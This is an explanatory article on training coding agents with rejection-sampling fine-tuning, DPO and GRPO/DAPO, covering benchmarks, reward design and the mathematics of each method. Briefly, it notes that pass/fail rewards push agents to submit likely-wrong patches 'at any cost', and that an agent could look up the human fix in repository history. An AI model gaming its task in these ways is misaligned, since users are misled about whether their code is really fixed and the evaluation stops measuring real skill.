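# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO for training coding agents: data needs and results

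## What is a coding agent, and what can be learned from its attempts?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository over many turns, issuing commands and reading their output, until it submits a change to the code. Programmers use such agents to fix bugs and add features. Software often comes with tests that can automatically check whether an attempt succeeded. Developers can therefore run an agent on thousands of tasks, sort the attempts into passes and failures, and use them to train the model.

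Three training methods recur in the published work. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), developers sample many attempts, keep those that pass the tests and train the model to imitate them. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train on pairs of attempts to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed reference model. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), they repeatedly sample a group of new attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. No published study appears to have run all three on one agent with the same tasks, so most of the evidence comes from comparisons of two.

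### One attempt at a GitHub issue

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of its tasks in full. The task comes from an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, filed by a user of the open-source Python library DeepChem. The user had built a dataset of ten rows and removed one with `set_shard()`, but `get_shape()` still returned a size of ten. The user added that the fix was "probably a simple one".

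A task consists of a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, a description of the problem (here the text of the issue) and hidden tests that judge the solution. The human developer's fix comes along for reference, but the agent receives neither the fix nor the tests. With the commands that Golubev and colleagues supply, an attempt could run like this:

1. The agent starts with the issue text and a command prompt at the top of the repository. It copies the user's example into a short script and runs it. The output shows ten rows, which confirms the bug.
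2. It searches the code for the two function names, finds them in a file of more than 2,000 lines, and opens the file at those places.
3. It works out that `set_shard()` writes the new data to disk while the dataset goes on reporting a size that it stored earlier. It edits the function.
4. It runs the script again and gets nine. It also runs the existing tests for that part of the library.
5. It deletes the script and issues the `submit` command, which ends the attempt. The changed lines form the patch.

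The human developer's fix was a single added line. An evaluation program applies the agent's patch to the code and runs the hidden test. The test builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and checks that `get_shape()` returns nine. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails.

Hidden tests do two jobs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the usual arrangement, in which both sorts of test accompany the pull request, the bundle of changes that resolved the issue. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in, so they check that the problem is gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after, so they check that the patch has not broken something else. A patch must pass all of them. The DeepChem task has one fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass tests, which means that a patch could repair `get_shape()`, damage another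 function and still earn the full reward. (Tests can also reject a correct fix.)

### What surrounds the model

A language model on its own only produces text. A program called the *scaffold* turns this text into commands, runs them and feeds back the output. It also supplies the instructions, the tools and the limits on length. SWE-agent and OpenHands are two common scaffolds. Golubev and colleagues follow SWE-agent, and their scaffold expects each turn to contain some reasoning and exactly one command in a fixed format. Two commands in one turn produce an error. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved only about 11% of the tasks in their main benchmark, and its main problem was badly formatted commands. So part of what a model can learn from its attempts is the conventions of one scaffold, which have little to do with debugging. A large early gain may come mostly from learning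 these conventions.

The choice of scaffold can change a model's score substantially without any training. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of similar tasks, ranged from 2.7% in an early scaffold to 28.3% in another. A simple scaffold can also score well. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team reported 65% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python. The default view of their leaderboard now runs every model in that scaffold, so scaffold differences don't affect the comparison.

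The commands run in an *environment*, a sandbox that holds the task's code and the right versions of everything the code depends on. It is usually a container, an isolated software package that a computer can start afresh for each attempt. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, describes using a container with no network access. It also deletes all of the repository's history after the date of the issue, because an agent could otherwise look up the human fix there.

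A *trajectory* is the full record of an attempt, including every action and every response from the environment. A *rollout* is the sampling of one trajectory from a model. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the trajectory so far. The agent samples its actions from these probabilities, so two rollouts on the same issue can differ as early as the first command, and one may pass while the other fails.

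Trajectories can be *on-policy*, meaning sampled from the current policy, or *off-policy*, meaning sampled from an older version of it or from another model. The other model is often a stronger *teacher model*, whose successful trajectories the weaker model learns to copy. Golubev and colleagues compiled a table of nine trained coding agents with 14 to 72 billion parameters, six of which had learned from a teacher.

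A teacher can supply successful trajectories for tasks that the weaker model never solves, but these trajectories contain moves the weaker model would seldom make and none of its own mistakes. On-policy trajectories do contain those mistakes, but they go out of date as soon as training changes the policy, and developers must then generate new ones. The choice of source also complicates comparisons between methods. If one study fine-tunes on a teacher's successes and another applies GRPO to a model's own attempts, the difference in their scores reflects the teacher as well as the method.

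### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

Because rollouts vary, researchers report two kinds of success rate. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt, usually averaged over several runs. *Pass@k* is the share that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of four tasks:

| Task | Attempts that pass | Success rate | Solved at least once? |
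|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 100% | yes |
| B | 2 of 4 | 50% | yes |
| C | 1 of 4 | 25% | yes |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0% | no |
| All four | 7 of 16 | pass@1 = 44% | pass@4 = 75% |

Pass@2 lies in between, at 58%. It is the chance that two attempts picked at random from the four include at least one success, averaged over the tasks. Of the six possible pairs, all six include a success for task A, five for task B, three for task C, and none for task D.

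Pass@k overstates how well an agent works in everyday use, because users must pick out the working patch without hidden tests. During training the tests are available, and the gap between pass@1 and pass@k indicates how many tasks the model can already solve sometimes but not reliably. Golubev and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 11.4% and a pass@10 of 31.0% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct before training. Their fully trained agent reached 39.0% and 58.4%, so the gap was still about a fifth of the tasks.

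### SWE-bench Verified and the scale of its scores

Most studies of these methods report pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with the developers of the original SWE-bench. They had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three people checked each task, and it was dropped if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68% of the tasks. In one task that was kept, from the algebra library SymPy, the issue reports that a function crashes on a particular expression, and the hidden test calls the function on the same expression. Most of the tasks are small. The screeners estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45.

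Closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, now solve nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0%, averaged over five trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). R&D World (2026), which collected figures from developers' system cards, lists two more Anthropic models at 95% or above. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matter more for the study of training methods because researchers can retrain them. Even small open-weight models have improved quickly. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, which has only 9 billion parameters, on 397 of the 500 tasks. It solved 57.2% of them before they trained it further.

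| Model | Weights | Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 33.2% | OpenAI, August 2024 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | open | 11.4% | Golubev and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | open | 39.6% | Golubev and colleagues, 2025 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 | open | 46.9% | Golubev and colleagues, 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | open | 57.2% (397 tasks) | Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 |
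| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 88.6% | R&D World, June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | closed | 95.5% | R&D World, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 96.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |

The nine trained agents in the table by Golubev and colleagues scored between 20.6% and 42.2%. All nine scored below a 9-billion-parameter model from 2026 that had no extra training, although the scaffolds differ and the task sets are not quite the same. Absolute scores from different papers are a poor basis for comparison. In the same table, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 11.4% in one study and 25.4% in another before either team trained it. That 14-point difference is larger than some of the gains that researchers attribute to training, so the more useful measure is the gain over the same starting model in the same setup.

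High scores on this benchmark are also somewhat suspect because the issues and their fixes are public and can end up in a model's training text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, for certain tasks, every frontier model tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI stopped publishing Verified scores for this reason and because some of the tests reject correct fixes. It recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. By July 2026, frontier models' scores on the public part of that set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had begun to examine the set for similar faults.

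The newest models are now often compared on benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified, and the gap between open and closed models depends heavily on which one is used. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, scores 59.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, against 65.8 for the closed Claude Opus 5.5. On Cognition's own FrontierCode 2.0, the scores are 19.9 and 47.3. Research on training methods still commonly uses SWE-bench Verified, where leaked solutions distort a comparison less if both methods start from the same model.

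### One verdict for dozens of turns

The reward for an attempt is *sparse*, because there is only one, and *delayed*, because it comes at the end. Golubev and colleagues allow their agent up to 80 turns and a trajectory of up to 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), after which the tests return a single pass or fail.

An attempt at the DeepChem issue can fail because the agent never finds the right file, or because it finds the file, understands the stored size and writes the correct line, but puts it in the wrong function. Both attempts earn 0. A successful attempt can likewise include twenty pointless searches before the key edit, and the reward of 1 applies equally to the searches and the edit. Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame is the *credit assignment* problem. With only the final reward, a training method has to treat every action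 in a trajectory alike and rely on useful actions, which over many attempts should appear more often in successes than in failures. Golubev and colleagues regard this as a fundamental difficulty in their training and describe the resulting updates as noisy and inefficient.

A weak model also produces few successes, and they are concentrated on a minority of tasks. If Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had the same 11.4% chance of success on every task, ten attempts would yield at least one success on about 70% of tasks. The measured figure was 31%. On the remaining 69%, all ten attempts scored zero, so the scores don't show which attempt came closest.

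The pass-or-fail reward also gives 0 to both a wrong patch and no patch, so an agent loses nothing by submitting a patch that is almost certainly wrong. Golubev and colleagues observe that this encourages submission "at any cost", though users would often prefer the agent to stop and report that it has no solution.

They propose several ways to learn more from each attempt but leave them to future work. Developers could train a second model to estimate how promising each step is. They could start several rollouts from the same half-finished trajectory, so that any difference in outcome must come from the later steps. They could also give partial credit, such as for passing some of the tests. Partial credit needs care because pass-to-pass tests already pass on the untouched code. On a task with one fail-to-pass test and nine pass-to-pass tests, an agent that changes nothing would pass nine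 out of ten.

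## How does each method learn from the same set of attempts?

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at one issue, such as the DeepChem bug, and three of the patches pass the hidden tests. RFT trains on the three passing trajectories and discards the other five. DPO can match each pass with each failure, which gives 15 pairs. GRPO uses all eight attempts and compares each reward with the group's average of 0.375.

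All three methods change the probability that the model gives to a trajectory. They differ in which trajectories they make more or less likely, and by how much.

### Which tokens count

Let $x$ be the task, $\tau_i$ the $i$-th trajectory and $R_i$ its reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model wrote $n_i$ tokens in that trajectory. Token number $t$ is $y_{i,t}$, and its context $c_{i,t}$ is everything that came before it: the issue, the model's earlier commands and the environment's replies. The policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, assigns a probability to each token given its context. The log-probability of the whole trajectory is then a sum:

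$$\log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$$

The environment's replies appear in the contexts but add no terms of their own. Golubev and colleagues define their agent's policy this way. Training code enforces this with a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that excludes every token the model did not write from the loss.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the model's choices and of the environment's responses to them. How the environment responds to a given command depends on the repository and its software, not on $\theta$. The response probabilities therefore drop out of the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest.

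Without a mask on the tokens that commands return, training would raise the probabilities of those tokens too, because the model can assign probabilities to them even though it didn't write them. A ten-token command that opens a file may return a thousand tokens of code, so most of the training would go into predicting file contents and test logs, which the agent never has to write. In DPO, the model could also reduce the loss by getting better at predicting the output in the passing trajectory, without changing any of its commands.

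### RFT: three trajectories to imitate

RFT minimises the negative log-likelihood of the passing trajectories:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\,R_i=1} \; \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} m_{i,t} \, \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens the model should imitate and 0 for the rest, and $N$ is the number of tokens with $m_{i,t}=1$. In the simplest version, every token the model wrote has a mask of 1. Golubev and colleagues set the mask to 0 for turns that triggered a formatting error. A passing attempt with one malformed command can then still serve as training data without teaching the model to repeat that command.

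Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is older than coding agents. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2017 work by Anthony and colleagues and treats it as the same algorithm as RAFT (Dong and colleagues, 2023). Yuan and colleagues applied it to mathematics, also in 2023. STaR, a closely related method from 2022, restarts from the original model in each round and shows the model the correct answer as a hint on problems it cannot solve. *BRiTE* (2025) connects these methods to expectation-maximisation, an older statistical technique that alternates between estimating hidden variables (here, the reasoning that leads to a right answer) and fitting a model to the estimates.

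RFT looks like plain imitation, but its first step is also a step of reinforcement learning. Let $p$ be the probability that the current model solves the task. Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) \big] \approx \frac{1}{8} \sum_{i=1}^{8} R_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x)$$

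The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over trajectories sampled from the policy, and the right-hand side estimates that average from the eight attempts. This estimate is REINFORCE, the *policy gradient* method that Williams published in 1992. The five failures have a reward of 0, so they add nothing to the sum. The gradients of the three successes remain, and RFT follows the same sum apart from a constant factor. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, makes the same point by giving every method a coefficient for each token. RFT's coefficient is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one.

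The match holds only if the current model produced the attempts. If a teacher model produced them, the same loss trains the student to imitate the teacher's successes, and its gradient no longer estimates the gradient of the student's success rate. Even when the model trains on its own attempts, the match ends after the first update, because the updated model would produce those attempts with different probabilities. RFT still keeps training on the same three trajectories, often for several passes.

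Developers can restore the match by sampling new attempts after each update, or they can reweight the old ones. Xiong and colleagues reweighted attempts at mathematics problems by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, with a cap on the ratio. Average accuracy across three benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 56.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without the cap, reweighting did worse than plain RFT.

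### DPO: up to 15 pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed DPO for human preferences (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). The usual approach at the time was to train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward. DPO reaches the same goal with a single loss. For a coding agent, tests can replace the human judge, so that a passing trajectory $\tau^+$ is preferred to a failing one $\tau^-$.

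The derivation starts with the objective of the second stage:

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[ r(x,\tau) \big] - \beta \, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The function $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over trajectories from the new policy. A larger $\beta$ makes moving away more expensive. This problem has an exact solution:

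$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x) \, \exp\!\Big( \frac{r(x,\tau)}{\beta} \Big)$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. With a reward of 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of any pass's probability to any failure's grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The number $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over all possible trajectories, so nobody can use the formula directly.

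Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They combine this with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that $\tau^+$ beats $\tau^-$ as $\sigma(r(x,\tau^+) - r(x,\tau^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both trajectories belong to the same task, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss:

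$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tau^+,\tau^-)}\big[ \log \sigma(M) \big], \qquad M = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^- \mid x)} \right]$$

The average runs over the pairs, and the *margin* $M$ measures how much the model's preference for the pass over the failure has grown since training began. The loss has no separate KL term. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the constraint enters through the reference model. Some developers of coding agents add an entropy term to the loss, which favours variety among the agent's actions.

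The Bradley–Terry model fits test results less well than human opinions. With rewards of 1 and 0, it predicts that a pass beats a failure only 73% of the time, since $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, but in the training data the pass always wins. The policy that solves the original objective has a margin of exactly 1, but the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows beyond that and has no minimum at any finite value. In practice, the length of training partly limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model.

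#### Why the push fades

The gradient of the loss for one pair shows how DPO spends its effort:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(-M) \, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau^- \mid x) \big]$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the pass relative to that of the failure. The weight $\sigma(-M)$ starts at 0.5, when the policy and the reference are identical, and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weight essential because the model's output could degenerate when they removed it.

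The following values assume $\beta = 0.1$. The gap is the term in square brackets in the definition of $M$, measured in natural logarithms.

| Gap opened since the start | Margin $M$ | Weight $\sigma(-M)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 |

The gap grows slowly for short answers but can grow almost at once for an agent's trajectories, because it is a sum over thousands of tokens. Suppose the model wrote 10,000 tokens in a passing attempt and 10,000 in a failing one. If training raises the probability of the average token in the pass by 0.25% and lowers it in the failure by the same amount, each trajectory's log-probability changes by 25 and the gap reaches 50. The pair's weight then falls from 0.5 to 0.007, so the pair has almost no further influence, although the agent would behave much as before at any single step.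 With 100-token answers, the same change per token would produce a gap of 0.5 and a weight of 0.49.

The gap also adds up changes across all tokens, so small shifts in wording across thousands of them can push a pair's weight close to 0 before the model has learned much about the one edit that separated the pass from the failure. If the gap starts moving in the wrong direction, the weight quickly approaches 1 instead. A smaller $\beta$ slows both effects, as does averaging over tokens instead of summing. *DeepSeekMath* writes the DPO loss with this average, although it departs from the derivation above.

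#### How both trajectories can become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the passing and failing trajectories, so it can fall while the passing trajectory becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the pass by 20 and that of the failure by 60. The gap is 40, the margin is 4, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the agent is now far less likely to repeat its successful attempt. The lost probability has gone to other trajectories, which nobody has tested.

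Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They reproduced it with one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. In a larger experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

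They attribute the effect to similarity between the two responses. When the model represents both in nearly the same way, an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. The features they share largely cancel in the subtraction, and what remains can raise the probability of a third response with a different meaning. The researchers scored this similarity using the model's internal representations. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding an imitation term for the preferred response.

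Razin and colleagues did not study coding agents, but their result suggests that displacement is a risk there too. Two attempts at one issue often open the same files, run the same tests and differ in only a few lines of code. Such pairs may be the most prone to displacement, even though they seem the most informative to a human reader.

### GRPO: eight advantages

GRPO gives each attempt a number, its *advantage*, that sets the direction and strength of the push:

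$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ is its standard deviation. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero. In the example, $\bar{R} = 3/8 = 0.375$ and $s = \sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} = 0.484$. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29$, and each failing attempt gets $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 = -0.77$. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage.

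*DeepSeekMath* derived GRPO from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm from 2017. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward at each point. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computing a second network would need. The method became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

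Subtracting the group average reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update. For a single task, the expected first step of $\frac{1}{8}\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R}) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x)$ is $\frac{7}{8}\nabla_\theta\, p$, the same direction that RFT follows. Suppose that all eight attempts begin by listing the files in the repository. RFT makes this command more likely because it occurs in all three passes. In GRPO, the three pushes of +1.29 and the five of −0.77 cancel out, apart from the effect of differing lengths, so the command is neither rewarded nor penalized. In DPO, a shared opening cancels within each pair.

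DPO and GRPO are even closer than this at the start. With all 15 pairs, each pass occurs in five and each failure in three. Every pair starts with the same weight, so DPO pushes each pass up and each failure down in the ratio 5 to 3. GRPO's values of 1.29 and 0.77 have the same ratio. If the eight attempts come from the model about to be trained, and ignoring length, the first step on this task has the same direction under both methods. After that, DPO usually keeps the same pairs and reduces their weights as the margins grow, while GRPO discards the attempts after one or a few updates and samples eight new ones.

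#### The clipped objective

When developers take several updates from one group, the model moves away from the version that produced the attempts. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_{i,t} = \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t}) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that did the sampling. It then maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \Big( \min\big( \rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i \big) - \beta D_{i,t} \Big) \right]$$

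The group size $G$ is 8 in the example. The *clip* function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.50 at sampling, training on a passing attempt stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.60, and training on a failing attempt stops lowering it once it reaches 0.40. The limit works in one direction only, so a token still receives the full correction if its probability has fallen in a passing attempt or risen in a failing one.

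The last term, $D_{i,t} = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$, estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at each token. It keeps the policy near its starting point, and here $\beta$ sets its strength. Immediately after sampling, the ratios subject to clipping all equal 1, so clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of samples, so clipping never took effect in its training.

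#### What DAPO changes

Many studies of coding agents, including that of Golubev and colleagues, use a variant called DAPO. A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong introduced it in *DAPO* (2025) after their first GRPO run on mathematics problems had fallen well short of DeepSeek's published result. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{DAPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{\sum_{i} n_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \min\big( \rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i \big) \right]$$

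on the condition that at least one attempt in the group passes and at least one fails.

The upper and lower clipping limits now differ, at $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2$. Under the old upper limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before clipping, while a token at 0.9 had a limit of 1.08, above the maximum possible probability. Likely tokens could therefore become nearly certain while unlikely ones barely changed. In the team's early runs, the sampled answers in some groups became nearly identical. The team kept the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would drive some tokens' probabilities towards zero.

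GRPO and DAPO also average over tokens differently. GRPO first averages over the tokens of each attempt, so a failed attempt of 20,000 tokens has the same total weight as one of 2,000, and each token in the longer attempt has a tenth of the weight. An agent that repeats the same search for 50 turns would be penalized only slightly for each repetition. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the batch at once, so every token has equal weight and longer attempts have more influence on the update.

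DAPO also subtracts a penalty from the reward of very long answers and drops the KL term, since a model that is learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Golubev and colleagues adapted the penalty to agents by counting turns instead of tokens:

$$R_{\text{final}} = R - \frac{T - L}{T_{\max} - L} \quad \text{if } T \geq L$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns in the attempt, $L$ is the number at which the penalty begins, and $T_{\max}$ is the limit. If the penalty began at 60 turns and the limit were 80, a passing attempt of 70 turns would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

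Finally, DAPO discards every group in which all attempts pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. As the team added its changes one at a time, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 50. Discarding uniform groups was the last change and raised the score from 42 to 50. The order may have affected how much each change gained, because each was added to a model that already had the earlier ones.

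### Which tasks get the most weight

With several tasks in the training set, the methods differ in how much each one counts. Let $p$ now be the share of a group's attempts that pass. The mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, substitutes these into the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

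A success on a task the agent rarely solves gets a large positive weight, and a failure on a task it nearly always solves gets a large negative one.

| Passes in eight | RFT: trajectories | DPO: possible pairs | GRPO: each pass | GRPO: each failure | GRPO: all passes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 3.87 |
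| 4 | 4 | 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

If an agent makes eight attempts at each of two tasks, and passes the hard one once and the easy one seven times, RFT trains on one trajectory from the hard task and seven from the easy one. DPO can form seven pairs from each task, and GRPO gives the passes on each task the same total weight, 2.65. In GRPO, an individual pass counts most when passes are rare, but the tasks with the greatest total weight are those the agent solves about half the time.

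The imbalance in RFT's data can be severe. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems, split about evenly into easy, medium and hard. After removing duplicates, Chaudhry had 7,961 correct answers to train on, of which only 595 (7%) came from hard problems. The figure may differ for coding tasks, but keeping every success favors easier tasks there too, because the number of successes is proportional to the success rate.

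*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes these differences as choices of what to maximise. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, as in RFT's first step on pooled data, training maximises the average of $p$ over all tasks. If developers instead average over the successes within each task, so that every solved task counts equally, training maximises approximately $\log p$. GRPO maximises approximately $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (up to a constant factor).

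The slope of each function shows how much a small improvement on a task is worth. For $p$, the slope is always 1. For $\log p$, it is $1/p$, which is 8 on a task with a success rate of one in eight and 1.1 on a task with a success rate of seven in eight. For GRPO, using the form $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, it is about 3 on both tasks and lowest at success rates between them. So GRPO gives extra weight to progress on hard tasks, as $\log p$ does, and also to removing the last failures from easy ones.

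It is less clear that any of this weighting helps. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another function to $p$ itself, and with only one task, maximizing any of them also maximizes $p$. Xiong and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation, which produces GRPO's weights, made little difference on mathematics problems.

### When every attempt fails, or every attempt passes

If all eight attempts fail, none of the methods learns anything from the tests. RFT has no trajectory to imitate, DPO has no pair, and in GRPO every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. If the objective includes a KL term, that term still pulls the model back towards the reference. Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the policy gradient removes the need for someone or something to produce a correct answer first.

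All-fail groups are common on hard tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. If it solves the task one time in a hundred, all eight will fail 92% of the time, and even 64 attempts would all fail about half the time. With RFT and DPO, developers can sample more attempts once and keep a rare success for the rest of training, use a passing trajectory from a teacher, or give the model a hint, as STaR does. Standard GRPO needs the current model to succeed within the group, and it has to sample new attempts each time the task comes up.

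Ignoring a group of attempts that all fail can be better than training on it. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with a version of REINFORCE that has rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. That version makes every answer in an all-fail group less likely without indicating what should replace them. They found that such groups considerably harmed training, and that GRPO's advantage over this version came mostly from ignoring them. When they removed both all-fail and all-pass groups from REINFORCE, its average accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 53.9% to 56.4%, about the same as GRPO's 56.3%.

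If all eight attempts pass, GRPO and DPO again learn nothing from the tests, but RFT trains on all eight. If the model truly never fails the task, the first RFT update is zero on average, because the success rate can't improve. Sampling noise still pushes the model towards the eight solutions it happened to produce. More passes over the same data strengthen this push and can make the model's attempts less varied. Developers can avoid this by dropping solved tasks or limiting how many trajectories each task contributes.

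All-pass groups become more common as a model improves. *DAPO* shows their share rising throughout training, which leaves fewer useful groups in a batch of fixed size. Discarding all-pass groups and sampling replacements keeps the number of useful groups constant, but the discarded attempts still use computing time. *DAPO* argues that the delay is often small because a batch usually has to wait for its longest answers anyway.

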